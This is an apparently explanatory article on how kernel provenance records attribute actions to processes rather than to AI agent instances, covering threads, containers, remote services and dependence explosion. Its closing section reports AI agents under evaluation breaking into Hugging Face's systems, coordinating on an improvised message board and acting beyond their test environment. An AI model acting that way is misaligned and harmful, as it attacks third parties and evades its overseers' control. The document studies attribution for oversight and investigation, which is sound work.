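# Operating-system processes and AI agent instances in provenance records: what the kernel's record can attribute and what the application must add

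## What the kernel records and what an agent instance is

Data provenance is the history of where a piece of data came from and which programs handled it. On a single computer, the kernel, the core of the operating system, is a good place to collect that history because a program must call the kernel whenever it opens a file, starts another program or sends data over a network. Investigators of computer intrusions have used such records since the early 2000s. The actors in these records are processes, which are running programs.

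Agents that use large language models now read files, run commands and call remote services. Someone who finds a leaked customer list or a broken configuration file may want to know which agent was responsible. But several agents can run inside one process, and one agent can act through many processes, so how much a record of processes reveals about agents depends on how the agents and processes are related.

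### Processes, threads and containers

A process is a running program with its own memory and open files. The kernel gives each process a numeric process identifier (PID). A process can contain several threads, flows of control that run at the same time and share the process's memory. According to Linux man-pages' *clone(2)* (2025), the reference page for the system call that creates processes and threads, Linux puts the threads of one process into a thread group. Each thread has its own identifier (TID), and all of them share a thread group identifier (TGID). A request to the kernel for the PID returns the TGID, so every thread in the group gets the same value.

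Starting a new program usually takes two steps. A process first calls fork to create a child, which begins as a copy of its parent with a new PID. The child then calls exec, which replaces the program it is running but keeps its PID. If one thread calls exec, the kernel terminates all the other threads in the same process. A process that hosts several agents must therefore create a child before it runs a command for one of them, or it would end the others.

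A socket is an endpoint through which a process exchanges data with another process, on the same machine or across a network. A container is a set of ordinary processes with their own view of the system, which the kernel provides through namespaces, and their own resource limits, which it sets through control groups. Programs usually ask a container daemon, a background service, to create containers. A process in a container can have several PIDs at once, one for each level of namespace nesting. In an example from the Linux man-pages, a process has PID 7 in the innermost namespace, 42 in the next and 31496 in the outermost.

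### The provenance graph

Audit frameworks place hooks on system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel, and log which process accessed which object. *SoK* (Inam, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a survey of this field, describes how provenance systems turn the log into a graph that an analyst can follow backward to a cause or forward to the consequences. The nodes are processes, files and sockets, and each edge represents one recorded action.

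Each edge points in the direction of influence. *Backtracking Intrusions* (King and Chen, 2005) defines these directions for BackTracker, an early system of this kind. A parent process creates its child and supplies the child's initial memory, so the edge runs from parent to child. A write creates an edge from the process to the file. A read creates an edge from the file to the process, and so does exec, because the program file determines what the process does next. Receiving data from a socket counts as a read, but matching it with the corresponding send on another computer requires both computers to cooperate.

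Every edge also carries a time. This makes a backward search useful, because a process that reads a file at time 10 does not depend on anything written to the file afterwards. BackTracker starts from a suspicious object and goes through the log from the last event to the first. It adds the source of any event that could have affected an object already in the graph early enough to matter. In one intrusion that King and Chen analysed, the 24-hour log held 155,344 objects and 1,204,166 events. A search from an altered login program reduced these to 5,281 objects and 9,825 events. Filtering rules left 24 objects and 28 events, though such rules can hide a step that mattered.

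The kernel reuses PIDs after processes exit, so BackTracker identifies a process by its PID and a version number. Versions also prevent loops in the graph. As *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (2018) explains, a process that both reads and writes a file depends on the file, while the file depends on the process. Recorders therefore create a new version of a node as information flows into it, so that each version depends only on the past.

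*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same ideas to language-model agents. It uses eBPF, a Linux mechanism for running small verified programs inside the kernel, to observe process creation, exec, exit, reads, writes and renames. The system marks an agent's root process, and the mark spreads to child processes, to files that marked processes write, and to unmarked processes that read those files. In the test scenario, an agent's script wrote and renamed a file, which an unrelated monitoring script on the same host later read. Agent-Warden reconstructed that chain in all 30 runs of each configuration. In a separate stress test, it added 0.2 to 3.5% to running time. The trace from Langfuse, a tool that logs what an instrumented application reports, did not contain the later read. Cui and colleagues scripted the scenario in advance, so the result demonstrates the mechanism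 but gives no success rate for ordinary agent work. It still shows why kernel provenance is attractive here, since it covers programs that nobody instrumented.

The mark is either present or absent, and all threads in a thread group share it. The system does not cover prompts or model calls.

### The conservative dependence rule

The graph has edges into and out of a process, but it doesn't show how data moves inside the process. A program can copy a value from one variable to another, or combine ten inputs into one output, without making a system call. Analysts fill this gap with the rule that an output *o* produced at time *t(o)* depends on every input *i* that the same process read at an earlier time *t(i)* < *t(o)*.

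Suppose a process reads file A, reads file B, writes file X, reads file D and writes file Y, in that order. Under the rule, X depends on A and B, and Y depends on A, B and D. The program may have built X from B alone, but nobody can tell that from the record. *MPI* (Ma, Zhai and colleagues, 2017) rightly lists the rule as an assumption.

The rule is conservative because it accepts false dependences to avoid missing true ones. It can still miss dependences that the recorder doesn't capture. Agent-Warden, for example, does not record memory-mapped files (files that a program accesses as if they were memory), so data that moves through them leaves no edge for the rule to use. Dependence is also a weak relation. King and Chen point out that affecting an object is not the same as controlling it, and a configuration file that a process read at startup may have had almost no bearing on what the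 process wrote an hour later.

The rule creates few false dependences for short-running programs. A compiler reads its source files, writes its output and exits, and the output probably depends on most of what it read. Lee, Zhang and Xu make this observation in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (2013). They contrast such programs with long-running ones that handle many unrelated inputs, where false dependences accumulate into what they call dependence explosion.

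### The control loop of an agent

A large language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when other software carries out the actions it requests. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) quotes a common short definition from the programmer Simon Willison, in which an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) divides the usual design into a model backend, a framework for executing tools, and a control loop that manages prompts, tool calls and state.

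The loop goes as follows:

1. The agent's runtime, the program that hosts the loop, assembles the context: the instructions, the task and whatever has happened so far.
2. The runtime sends the context to the model. For a hosted model this means network traffic; OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes a command-line agent that sends HTTP requests to OpenAI's model service.
3. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command or a file edit.
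4. The runtime carries out the tool call.
5. The runtime adds the result to the context and goes back to step 2.

*AgentArmor* (2025) gives much the same sequence, with an optional step in which the model writes out its reasoning before it requests a tool. In OpenAI's description, the loop ends when the model stops requesting tools and produces a message for the user. Anthropic calls each full cycle a turn in the documentation for its agent software, whereas in OpenAI's post a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

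Only steps 2 and 4 normally produce events that matter to kernel provenance. Assembling the context, interpreting the response and storing the result can all happen in the runtime's memory, where the kernel records nothing.

An agent instance is one run of this loop with its own context, from its creation to its end. *Inference after coding agents* uses "run" or "session" for nearly the same thing, one execution of the loop from the initial prompt to the final answer. People also call several related things "agents", but these are distinct from the instance.

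An agent definition is a reusable description from which a runtime starts instances. It contains a name, instructions, a set of tools and a version. *Open Agent Specification (Agent Spec)* (2025), a proposed common format for such descriptions, treats the agent as a standalone component so that developers can use it in several workflows without duplicating it. Two instances of the same definition can behave quite differently, even with identical contexts, because model output is usually partly random.

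The model is shared even more widely. Its parameters do not change during use and it keeps no memory between conversations, so one model can serve any number of instances. *Position* (2025), a paper on how language-model agents differ from agents in the usual sense, notes that this makes it hard to tell one agent from another, or from the model itself, from outputs alone.

A conversation is text, so a runtime can save the messages when one instance ends and load them into the context of a new instance the next day. The conversation then spans two instances.

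The process is the unit most easily confused with the agent instance, partly because some designs make each instance a single process. In *Quine* (2026), an agent's identifier is its process ID (PID), and an agent creates a subordinate agent through fork and finishes by exiting. An agent's control loop does not require this design. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) argues that a PID or a user account is a static identity, whereas an agent's identity also includes its current goal, model and skills, which can change while it runs.

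### A worked example

In this constructed example, a Python process with PID 4100 runs three agent instances: a planner P and two subagents, R and C. The control loops of all three run inside this process, which makes it a shared runtime process. P has already started R and C when the record begins. Eight events follow, in order. The example includes only one exchange with the model service, but a real run would have many more. All PIDs are the host machine's.

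| Event | True account | Kernel's account |
|---|---|---|
| e1 | 4100 reads customers.csv for R | 4100 reads customers.csv |
| e2 | 4100 reads settings.yaml for C | 4100 reads settings.yaml |
| e3 | 4100 exchanges data with the model service over one shared connection, for R and C | 4100 sends and receives data on one socket |
| e4 | 4100 starts process 4127, a test run, for C | 4100 starts 4127 |
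| e5 | 4100 asks the container daemon for a container, for R | 4100 sends data to the daemon's socket |
| e6 | Process 4203, in R's container, writes result.json for R | 4203 writes result.json |
| e7 | 4100 writes report.md for C | 4100 writes report.md |
| e8 | 4100 sends a request to remote agent S for R | 4100 sends data to a remote address |

"For R" means that the runtime did the work on behalf of R's control loop. It does not indicate why the model requested the action, such as whether a user's instruction or a stray sentence in a file prompted the request. Similarly, the causal links in *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime that keeps its own records of agent activity, represent structural relations among those records, not what the model was responding to.

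In the true account, R and C pass nothing to each other during these events, either directly or through P, so the report that C writes at e7 does not depend on customers.csv. Under the conservative rule it does, because process 4100 read customers.csv at e1 and wrote report.md at e7. The rule also makes report.md depend on settings.yaml and on everything that arrived from the model service at e3. An investigator who asks whether customer data could have reached the report can conclude only that it is possible, because nothing in the right-hand column rules it out. By the same reasoning, the request to S at e8 depends on settings.yaml, which the runtime read only for C.

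The right-hand column omits every "for". This loses information in two ways. First, several instances map to one process. Seven of the eight events carry PID 4100, and they belong to R, C or both. P runs in the same process but has no event of its own in the list. Long before language-model agents existed, King and Chen noted that logging at the level of the operating system treats an application as a whole and cannot separate the objects inside it. An agent instance in a shared runtime process is such an object.

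One instance also maps to several processes. C acts through processes 4100 and 4127. R acts through 4100 and 4203, and its request at e8 triggers work by S on another machine, under another kernel. The record connects 4127 to 4100, because 4100 started it, but has no edge from 4100 to 4203, whose ancestry leads to the container daemon.

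## Several agents in one process

In the worked example, P, R and C all run inside process 4100. Agent frameworks commonly work this way. According to *Quine*, which proposes the opposite design, existing frameworks manage agents as objects inside a single application process and use their own scheduling logic and message queues. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft standard for what applications report about agents, has a category for in-process agents, with LangChain and CrewAI agents as examples.

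### Agents as objects

In AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building groups of agents, an agent can be little more than an object, which is a bundle of data and functions in a program's memory. The runtime in Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_core._single_threaded_agent_runtime* keeps the agents in an in-memory dictionary that maps each agent's identifier to its object. All the agents share one message queue. To deliver a message, the runtime takes it from the queue, looks up the recipient and calls a function on the recipient's object. Neither delivering a message this way nor adding an agent to the dictionary requires a system call.

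Microsoft's *Agent Runtime Environments* describes AutoGen's standalone runtime, in which all the agents run in one process. AutoGen also has a distributed runtime, in which worker programs, possibly on different machines, run the agents and exchange messages through a host. Each worker can run more than one agent. Developers can switch between the two runtimes without changing the agents' code, so the code doesn't show whether an agent shared a process with others.

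Other developers document similar arrangements. An example program from OpenAI runs four agents on the same product review at once and gives their results to a fifth. OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, shows how to run several agent tasks in parallel from one program. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature of the coding agent Claude Code, in which a lead agent works with teammates. The teammates run "in-process" by default, but users can give each one its own terminal pane instead.

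### One thread, many agents

An agent spends much of its time waiting for the model to reply or for a command to finish. An event loop uses that time to run other agents. It runs many tasks in turn on one thread, where a task is a function that can pause partway and continue later. According to *Developing with asyncio*, Python's guide to its standard event-loop library, only one task can run in a thread at a time, and when that task reaches an `await` expression, Python suspends it and the loop runs the next task.

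The first three events of the worked example could happen as follows:

1. The loop runs R's task, which reads customers.csv (e1) and then awaits the connection to the model service, which is still opening.
2. Python suspends R's task. Its variables and its current position stay in the process's memory, and control returns to the loop.
3. The loop runs C's task, which reads settings.yaml (e2) and awaits the same connection.
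4. No task can continue, so the loop makes a system call that blocks until one of its sockets is ready.
5. The connection opens. The loop resumes each task in turn, and each sends its request (e3). When a reply arrives, the loop reads it and resumes the task that was waiting for it.

The switch from R to C happens between steps 2 and 3, when one function returns and the loop calls another, without involving the kernel. Events e1 and e2 carry the same PID and TID, and nothing in the record distinguishes them. Logging the kernel's scheduling decisions would not help, because the kernel schedules threads and this thread may keep running throughout. The system call in step 4 concerns sockets and does not include which task is waiting for which socket.

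Even a list of the tasks would not match the list of agents, because AutoGen's runtime creates a new task for every message and so spreads one agent instance's work over many tasks.

### Thread pools

In an event loop, a function that never pauses holds up every other task. In Python, for example, a calculation that takes one second delays all the other tasks by one second. Programs therefore move such work to a thread pool, a set of threads that each run jobs from a queue, one after another.

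Agent frameworks also run tools on worker threads. Since version 0.8.0 of its Agents SDK, OpenAI has run ordinary synchronous tool functions on worker threads instead of the event loop's thread. OpenAI's release notes include a warning for developers whose tools depend on thread-local state, which is data that a program keeps separately for each thread. LangGraph, LangChain's library for agent workflows, uses both tasks and threads. Its *AsyncBackgroundExecutor* runs asynchronous work as tasks on the current event loop, while its *BackgroundExecutor* sends synchronous work to a thread pool. A thread pool need not belong to any one agent. The function that OpenAI's SDK uses to run tools on worker threads draws on the event loop's default pool, according to the documentation of genro-asgi, a Python library.

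Suppose that process 4100 has two pool threads, with TIDs 4111 and 4112, and that three events of the example fall to them like this:

| Event | Agent instance | Thread |
|---|---|---|
| e1: read customers.csv | R | 4111 |
| e2: read settings.yaml | C | 4112 |
| e7: write report.md | C | 4111 |

Treating each thread as a separate actor and applying the conservative rule to it gives the wrong dependencies for report.md. It falsely links the report to customers.csv and misses the link to settings.yaml, which C read before writing the report. Applying the rule to the whole process at least keeps the link to settings.yaml.

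Lee and colleagues describe both problems in older software. Firefox and the Apache web server reuse pool threads for unrelated requests, so two events on the same thread may have no connection. In Firefox, the thread that handles a page queues its file writes for another thread to carry out, so one thread received a malicious download and another saved it.

A thread identifier would identify an agent instance if the runtime reserved one thread for each instance and did all of that instance's work there. Even then the threads would share memory, so data could pass between the agents without a system call.

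### Merged connections

Shared connections similarly prevent the kernel from attributing network traffic to individual agents. Opening an encrypted connection takes time, so client libraries commonly keep a pool of open connections and use whichever is free for the next request. HTTP/2, a newer version of the web's transfer protocol, also lets several requests share one connection at once, with their data interleaved. The numbers that distinguish the requests are encrypted. For e3, the kernel can record how much data process 4100 sent and received on one socket, but not which part was R's.

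A shared socket can also reconnect agents that an analyst has separated by other means. Suppose the analyst has correctly divided process 4100 into R and C. R sent a request over the socket, which gives an edge from R to the socket, and C later received a reply, which gives an edge from the socket to C. Together with R's read and C's write, these edges form a path from customers.csv to report.md. The path represents a real influence only if the model service mixed the two conversations, which it should not do.

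OpenAI's *Multi-agent* describes a beta feature in which an application sends one request and a root agent on OpenAI's side creates and coordinates subagents. By default, up to three subagents can be active at once, with no fixed limit on the total. Any of the agents can request a tool that the developer has defined, and the local application has to run it. Over ordinary HTTP, the response ends once every active agent has finished or is waiting for a tool result. The application then runs all the pending calls and returns their results together in a new request. The local kernel's record would contain one process that reads files for several agents and sends the results in a batch, although none of the agents' control loops runs on that machine.

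The application receives the agents' names. Each item in the response can include one, such as `/root/reviewer`. OpenAI's sample program uses these names to decide where to print text, but it passes only the tool's name and arguments to the tool function.

### The number of false links

Under the conservative rule, this sharing causes dependence explosion. In a case that Lee and colleagues constructed, a user kept a browser and an email program open for 29 minutes, visited 11 websites and received 14 emails, one of which led to a malicious download. The graph from the system-call log linked the browser to 225 network connections, any of which could have supplied the file. Ma and colleagues built a similar case with Firefox and a file-sharing program. Its graph had more than 500 nodes, and most of the files and connections were attached to those two processes.

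A simple count gives the size of the error for agents. Suppose *n* agent instances run in one process and pass nothing to each other. Each reads *r* files and then writes *w* files, and all the files are different. Suppose also that every read in the process comes before the first write, which can happen when the instances start together.

The process makes *nr* reads and *nw* writes. The rule links every write to every earlier read, which gives

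*nr* × *nw* = *n*²*rw* links.

Only the links between reads and writes of the same instance can be true. There are *rw* of these for each instance and *nrw* in all, so their share is

*nrw* / *n*²*rw* = 1/*n*.

With 20 instances, 10 reads each and 5 writes each, the rule produces 20,000 links, of which 1,000 are true. An investigator who starts from one written file gets 200 possible sources, but the agent that wrote the file read only 10 of them. The share of true links depends only on the number of instances, so giving each agent fewer files to read or write does not improve it.

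This count overstates the true links, because it treats an output as depending on everything its own agent had read. It also overstates the false links, because it assumes that all the agents finish reading before any of them writes, which is rare. If the instances run strictly one after another, the writes of the *k*th instance link only to the reads of the first *k* instances. The total is then *n*(*n* + 1)*rw*/2 and the true share is 2/(*n* + 1). For the same 20 instances, that is 10,500 links, of which about 9.5% are true. Running agents one at a time therefore raises the true share by less than a factor of two. In a server process that has handled 1,000 instances in sequence, only about 0.2% of the links are true, even though no two instances ever ran together.

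The work may also be uneven. If instance *i* makes *rᵢ* reads and *wᵢ* writes, and all the reads again come first, the share is

Σ*rᵢwᵢ* / (Σ*rᵢ* × Σ*wᵢ*).

The calculation assumes that nothing passes between the agents. Under that assumption, when some agents only read and others only write, the numerator is zero and every link is false. But this division of labour is common because the readers hand their findings to the writers. In OpenAI's example with five agents, the program joins the outputs of the first four into one string and passes it to the fifth. If the first four had read files and the fifth had written one, the links between them would be true. In the calculation with 20 agents, 1,000 links are true if the agents share nothing, and as many as 20,000 could be true if they share everything before they write.

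### Two runs with the same record

When agents pass data to each other in memory, the system-call record may not contain the information needed to find the true links among the 20,000, even with a better analysis.

In two versions of the worked example, settings.yaml names a customer, Acme, and customers.csv also lists Acme. In both, the runtime inserts a customer's name into C's report after the exchange with the model service at e3.

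- In the separate run, the runtime takes the name from what C read in settings.yaml.
- In the sharing run, R passes the name from customers.csv to C in memory, and the runtime uses that copy.

Both runs can produce events e1 to e8 in the same order and at the same recorded times, and the contents of report.md are identical. But the report depends on customers.csv only in the sharing run. If someone had changed the name in customers.csv beforehand, the report would have changed in the sharing run but not in the separate run.

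The two runs have the same record, so a deterministic analysis of it returns the same answer for both. The correct answers differ, so any definite answer is wrong for one of the runs. Randomizing the analysis doesn't help. If it returns "depends" with probability *p* and "does not depend" otherwise, it is wrong with probability *p* in the separate run and 1 − *p* in the sharing run, and at least one of these probabilities is a half or more. The answer "may depend" is correct for both runs, and the conservative rule already gives it.

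The argument has four premises:

1. R and C can exchange data without a system call.
2. The record covers system calls but not operations in memory.
3. The two runs can make the same calls with the same recorded details.
4. The analyst has no other evidence, such as the application's logs or source code.

Whether agents exchange data without a system call depends on the framework. AutoGen's standalone runtime puts each message on a queue in memory as an object and passes that object directly to the recipient's function. In Claude Code's agent teams, each agent instead has a mailbox, a JSON file whose name contains the agent's name, and Claude Code reports a message as sent only after writing it to the recipient's file. A message between teammates in the same process therefore leaves a write and a later read in the kernel's record, and the file's path identifies the recipient. If R and C used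 only such mailboxes, the two runs would leave different records and the argument would not apply to them.

Capturing the bytes that a process writes can help in many cases. If report.md contained a customer's phone number that occurred in customers.csv and in nothing else the process had read, an investigator would have good evidence of a link. But in the two runs above, the bytes are the same because both files contain the name. The example was designed that way, but text matching can also fail without such a coincidence. The lack of a match does not rule out a link, because a model can summarise a table without repeating any of its entries. R might also tell C to leave out the section on refunds because of something in customers.csv, in which case the file influences the report even though none of its text appears there.

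When the order of events allows a link, as it does here, timing gives only weak evidence of whether there was one. In Lee and colleagues' Firefox case, the connection closest in time to the file write was to Google, and 21 harmless connections were active between the malicious page and the write. More precise clocks would not solve this, because passing a small object in memory takes very little time compared with the normal variation in a program's running time. The sharing run therefore need not be slower than the separate run.

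Tracing memory changes the conclusion. A tool that marks the bytes from customers.csv when the process reads them, and carries the mark along with every copy, would find it on the name in report.md in the sharing run but not in the separate run. This is consistent with the argument, because the tool uses information that is not in the system-call record. It has to observe the program's instructions, or at least the relevant ones, and may miss some of those if it records only a selection. Ma and colleagues examined earlier systems that divide a process into execution units, stretches of work that each serve one task. These systems run the program on sample inputs to find the memory accesses that connect the units. When the sample runs for Firefox did not include the "Go back" button, the reconstructed chain broke at a page where the user had gone back several times.

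Memory tracing also cannot follow marked text through a hosted model once R's context leaves the machine, so even a complete trace of process 4100 has a gap at every exchange like e3. The local tool can leave the reply unmarked and miss real influence, or mark the whole reply and create false links from everything in the context.

If the source code contains no way for R's data to reach C, an investigator could rule out the run in which R shared data with C. Many frameworks, however, give agents a general way to send messages, and whether R uses it depends on what the model returns during the run. The code then allows both runs, and an investigator can't tell from it which one took place.

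A log of the messages would distinguish them, provided that R used the framework's message function and not a shared variable. AutoGen's code already creates one event when the runtime accepts a direct message and another when it delivers it, each with fields for the sender, the receiver and the content.

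## One agent across several processes, containers and remote services

Even if an investigator could sort every event of process 4100 correctly among P, R and C, those events would not include the work the agents did in other processes or on other machines. How much of that work the local kernel's record can connect to 4100 depends on how the work left the process.

### Child processes

At e4, process 4100 starts C's test run as process 4127, and the kernel records 4100 as its parent. It then records everything the test run reads or writes under PID 4127. If the test run starts four worker processes and each worker starts a compiler, the record contains all nine processes as a tree under 4100.

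The record does not show which agent requested the test run, and it could have been P, R or C. But all nine processes ran for the same agent, so if the investigator learns from another source that C requested e4, they can attribute the whole tree to C.

The conservative rule also carries the parent's inputs into the child. Process 4100 read customers.csv at e1 and started 4127 at e4, so every file that the test run writes appears to depend on customers.csv, which C never saw. The child does begin with a copy of the parent's memory, which may contain R's data, but exec discards that copy. After exec, the child mainly keeps the command's arguments, environment variables, working directory and any files or sockets that the runtime left open. Python's standard function for starting programs closes most inherited files by default. A recorder that captures the arguments, environment and open files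 therefore gives an investigator a much shorter list of ways customer data could have reached the test run through e4.

Some runtimes start a shell once and keep it open, so that a change of directory or a new variable lasts from one command to the next. The kernel records one fork for the shell. The runtime sends later commands to the shell as data through a pipe, a one-way channel between processes, and the shell starts the programs. Giving each agent its own shell makes attribution easier because all of the agent's commands descend from one process, but if several agents share a shell, their commands have the same parent and an analyst cannot tell from the process tree which agent issued each one.

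A command can also leave a process running after it exits. Suppose C's test run starts a web server in the background and then exits. Linux gives the server a new parent, usually process 1, the first process on the machine. A list of running processes made the next day would not show the server's connection to 4100, but a log covering the server's creation would. If R also sends requests to that server, the server is doing work for R even though C's command started it. A process's ancestry therefore shows who started it, but not always whom it is working for.

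### Containers

At e5, the runtime asks the container daemon for a container for R. With Docker, a widely used container system, the request normally goes through these steps:

1. Process 4100 sends the request to Docker's daemon through a local socket.
2. The daemon passes it to containerd, another background service, which manages containers.
3. Containerd starts a shim, a small process that supervises one container.
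4. The shim runs a program called runc, which sets up the namespaces and control groups, starts the container's first process and exits.
5. Linux makes the shim the parent of that first process.

The process tree therefore does not connect 4203 to 4100. An investigator who follows the tree up from 4203 reaches the container services, which would be 4203's ancestors no matter which program requested the container.

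A recorder can also build a path from 4100 to 4203 by matching the two ends of each local socket, because data passed from 4100 to the daemon and from the daemon to containerd. But the daemon and containerd run for weeks and serve every program on the machine. If the daemon had already handled requests from 40 other clients when R's request arrived, the conservative rule connects 4203 to all 41 clients. A reasonable guess is that the most recent request before the container started caused it to start, but this can be wrong if two requests arrive together, or if the daemon has to download the container's files and starts the container for a later request first.

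Docker gives each container a long ID, returns it to the program that asked for the container, and normally includes it in the name of the container's control group. The kernel tracks the control group of every process, so a recorder can establish that 4203 belongs to a particular container. But Docker sends the ID to 4100 as ordinary data on a socket, and system-call logs usually record the size of such data without its contents. Even the contents would connect the container only to 4100, because the link between the container and R is held in the runtime's memory.

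Once the container exists, the runtime can send it commands in two ways. It can ask the daemon to run each one, which again goes through the container services, or it can keep a small server running inside the container and send commands to it over a network connection. In the second case, the kernel's record shows 4100 exchanging data directly with a process in the container, which is much better evidence than a request to a busy daemon. If only R uses the container, a single statement that the container belongs to R is enough to attribute every process in it. If all three agents work in the same container, the investigator has the same problem as in process 4100.

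The same file can also have different paths in a container and on its host. The process that writes result.json at e6 may use the path `/workspace/result.json`, while the file appears in the user's project folder on the host. A recorder that compares paths would treat these as two files. Linux identifies a file internally by its device number and inode number, which are the same in both places if the host shares the folder directly with the container.

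Some sandboxes put the container inside a virtual machine for stronger isolation. The virtual machine's own kernel handles the system calls of the programs inside it, while the host's kernel records a process that runs the virtual machine and reads and writes a disk image. Unless the virtual machine passes file operations to the host, e6 would be missing from the host's record, and the investigator would need a second recorder inside the virtual machine.

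### Model services and the tools they run

At e3, the kernel records only encrypted traffic to a remote address. Even the address may not identify the model service, because many services share the addresses of a content delivery network. Companies also send model traffic through their own gateways. Process 4100 then connects only to the gateway, whose connection to the model provider may carry requests from the whole company.

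This gap matters because the model's reply determines what the agent does next. C started the test run because a reply asked for it. The record is consistent with this, since it shows data arriving at e3 and a new process at e4, but it would look the same if the reply to R had asked for the test run.

The amount of data sent can also mislead an investigator. Some model services keep the conversation on their own servers, and the client sends only a new message and the conversation's identifier. The service may then answer a request of a few hundred bytes using a customer list that the runtime uploaded days earlier. If the investigator's record begins after the upload, it contains only the small request.

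Providers also run some tools themselves, commonly web search and code execution. Suppose R needs a page from a supplier's website, a step outside the eight events. With a local tool, the model returns a tool call, process 4100 downloads the page, and the runtime sends the page's text to the model in the next request. The local kernel records the connection to the supplier. With the provider's tool, the provider downloads the page on its own machine and the model continues with the result. Process 4100 receives a single reply, perhaps a few seconds later than usual, and the local kernel records no tool process and no connection to the supplier.

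If text on the page misled the model and process 4100 later deleted a file because of it, an investigator with only the local record could trace the cause to the model service's address but not to the page. Code execution leaves a similar gap. If the runtime uploads customers.csv and the provider runs a script on it, the local record contains the read of the file, an upload and a download. The script and its intermediate files exist only under the provider's kernel.

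The provider's response may list the tools that the model used. The application receives this list in process 4100 and can save it, but the kernel handles it as encrypted bytes.

### Remote agents

At e8, process 4100 sends a request to S, a separate agent instance that then works for R. A full account of anything S does must name both S, which carried out the action, and R, which asked for it. The local kernel's record contains neither name.

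If the operators of both machines keep kernel provenance and share it, an investigator can try to join the two records at the connection. Each side records the addresses and ports at both ends. On a direct connection these usually match, but many connections are indirect. Address translation, which lets a whole office use one public address, replaces the sender's address and port. A load balancer accepts the connection and opens a new one to whichever server is free. The investigator then also needs the logs of these devices, and clocks that agree closely enough to compare the entries.

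A successful match pairs process 4100 with the server process that received the request. If that server hosts 10 agents, there are 3 × 10 = 30 possible pairs of requesting and working agents, of which one is correct. If S passes part of the task to another server that also hosts 10 agents, there are 300 possible chains. The number grows with every server because each kernel records which process sent or received the data, but not which agent inside it. An identifier carried in the request, for example in a trace header, avoids this growth, but the applications have to supply it.

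Long tasks can also break the recorded link between a request and its result. S may accept the task, close the connection and make the result available an hour later. Process 4100 then collects it over a new connection, perhaps to a different server. Even if the two kernels record both connections perfectly, their records don't show that the second connection returned the result of the task sent over the first.

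### Saved and resumed runs

An agent may have to wait days, for example for a person to approve a payment. Instead of keeping a process alive, the runtime can save the agent's state and exit, and a new process can load that state later. If the new process continues the same run where it stopped, one agent instance has used two runtime processes. If it starts a new run with the old messages, there are two instances. The kernel's record can be identical in both cases, with one process writing a file and a later process reading it.

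Suppose process 4100 saves R's state after e8 and exits, and process 5230 loads it the next morning. The saved file, not the process tree, connects them, because 4100 wrote it and 5230 read it. But 4100 also ran C, so under the conservative rule the saved state depends on settings.yaml, and everything 5230 writes after loading it inherits the false link.

Several coding agents leave such files on the local disk. Hugging Face's *Agent Traces* lists the folders where Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Pi store their sessions as JSONL files (text files with one record on each line). A process that reads one of these files has not necessarily resumed the session, because backup programs and programs that upload sessions to Hugging Face's trace viewer read these files too. Two processes might also load the same file and continue the session separately, and at most one of the continuations can be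 the original run.

When the runtime saves its state in a remote database, the kernel's record lacks even the link through the file. The local kernel records that process 4100 sent data to the database's address and that process 5230 later received data from it, but any other program that uses the database might leave similar records.

R's container can outlast process 4100. If the saved state includes the container's ID, process 5230 can connect to the same container and continue the work there. R has then acted through processes 4100, 4203 and 5230, but the process tree doesn't link any two of them.

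### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure its models' ability to attack software. Several organisations investigated using different records, and their accounts describe the same events in very different units.

OpenAI's technical report describes a test environment that gave each run its own container, whereas several agents share the single Python process 4100. The agents in the report started in separate containers, and their activity converged at shared services and on machines outside the test environment. The case is therefore closer to R's container and to the request at e8.

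Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the intrusion into the company's systems to an autonomous agent framework that acted through many short-lived sandboxes. The company had records of more than 17,000 events but did not yet know which model was responsible for them.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gave a longer account on July 27. According to its summary, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, investigators recovered some of the logs from an outside code sandbox that had served as a base for the intrusion. To attribute the actions, they matched these logs to shell commands and then to Hugging Face's own platform logs. They identified about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13 and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. An animated replay, Hugging Face's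 *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), arranges the actions by phase and by day.

The summary calls the actor "the agent" throughout. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, a page by skybrian in a personal link collection, quotes a passage from the same account that also uses this term. According to the passage, each short-lived environment started from scratch, yet the agent rebuilt its tools and continued. Hugging Face described activity in a series of separate environments as the work of one continuing actor.

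*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing the actions and reasoning of a single run. They also had an archive of more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board the agents had improvised in Artifactory, OpenAI's internal repository for software packages.

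OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 that used the message board, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. From when each agent first took part, Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing joined it.

| Unit | Approximate count | Records behind the count |
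|---|---|---|
| Recovered actions | 17,600 | Outside sandbox and Hugging Face's platform |
| Clusters of actions | 6,280 | Outside sandbox and Hugging Face's platform |
| Messages and files | More than 70,000 | Message archive |
| Agents that communicated | 1,200 | Transcripts and message archive |
| Agents that took part in the attack | 700 | Transcripts and message archive |

Dividing Hugging Face's figures by 700 gives about 25 actions and 9 clusters for each participating agent. These averages are very rough, because the two investigations used different records and neither set was complete. Still, they show that clusters are a poor substitute for agents, since counting each cluster as a separate agent would give a total about nine times too high. A reader who took "the agent" literally would have counted only one.

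Hugging Face's wording was reasonable for its purpose. The company had to close the weaknesses and replace the stolen credentials, and neither job depended much on the number of runs. The wording would be a problem only for someone who wanted to know which run had taken a particular action, or whether the same run had started and finished something.

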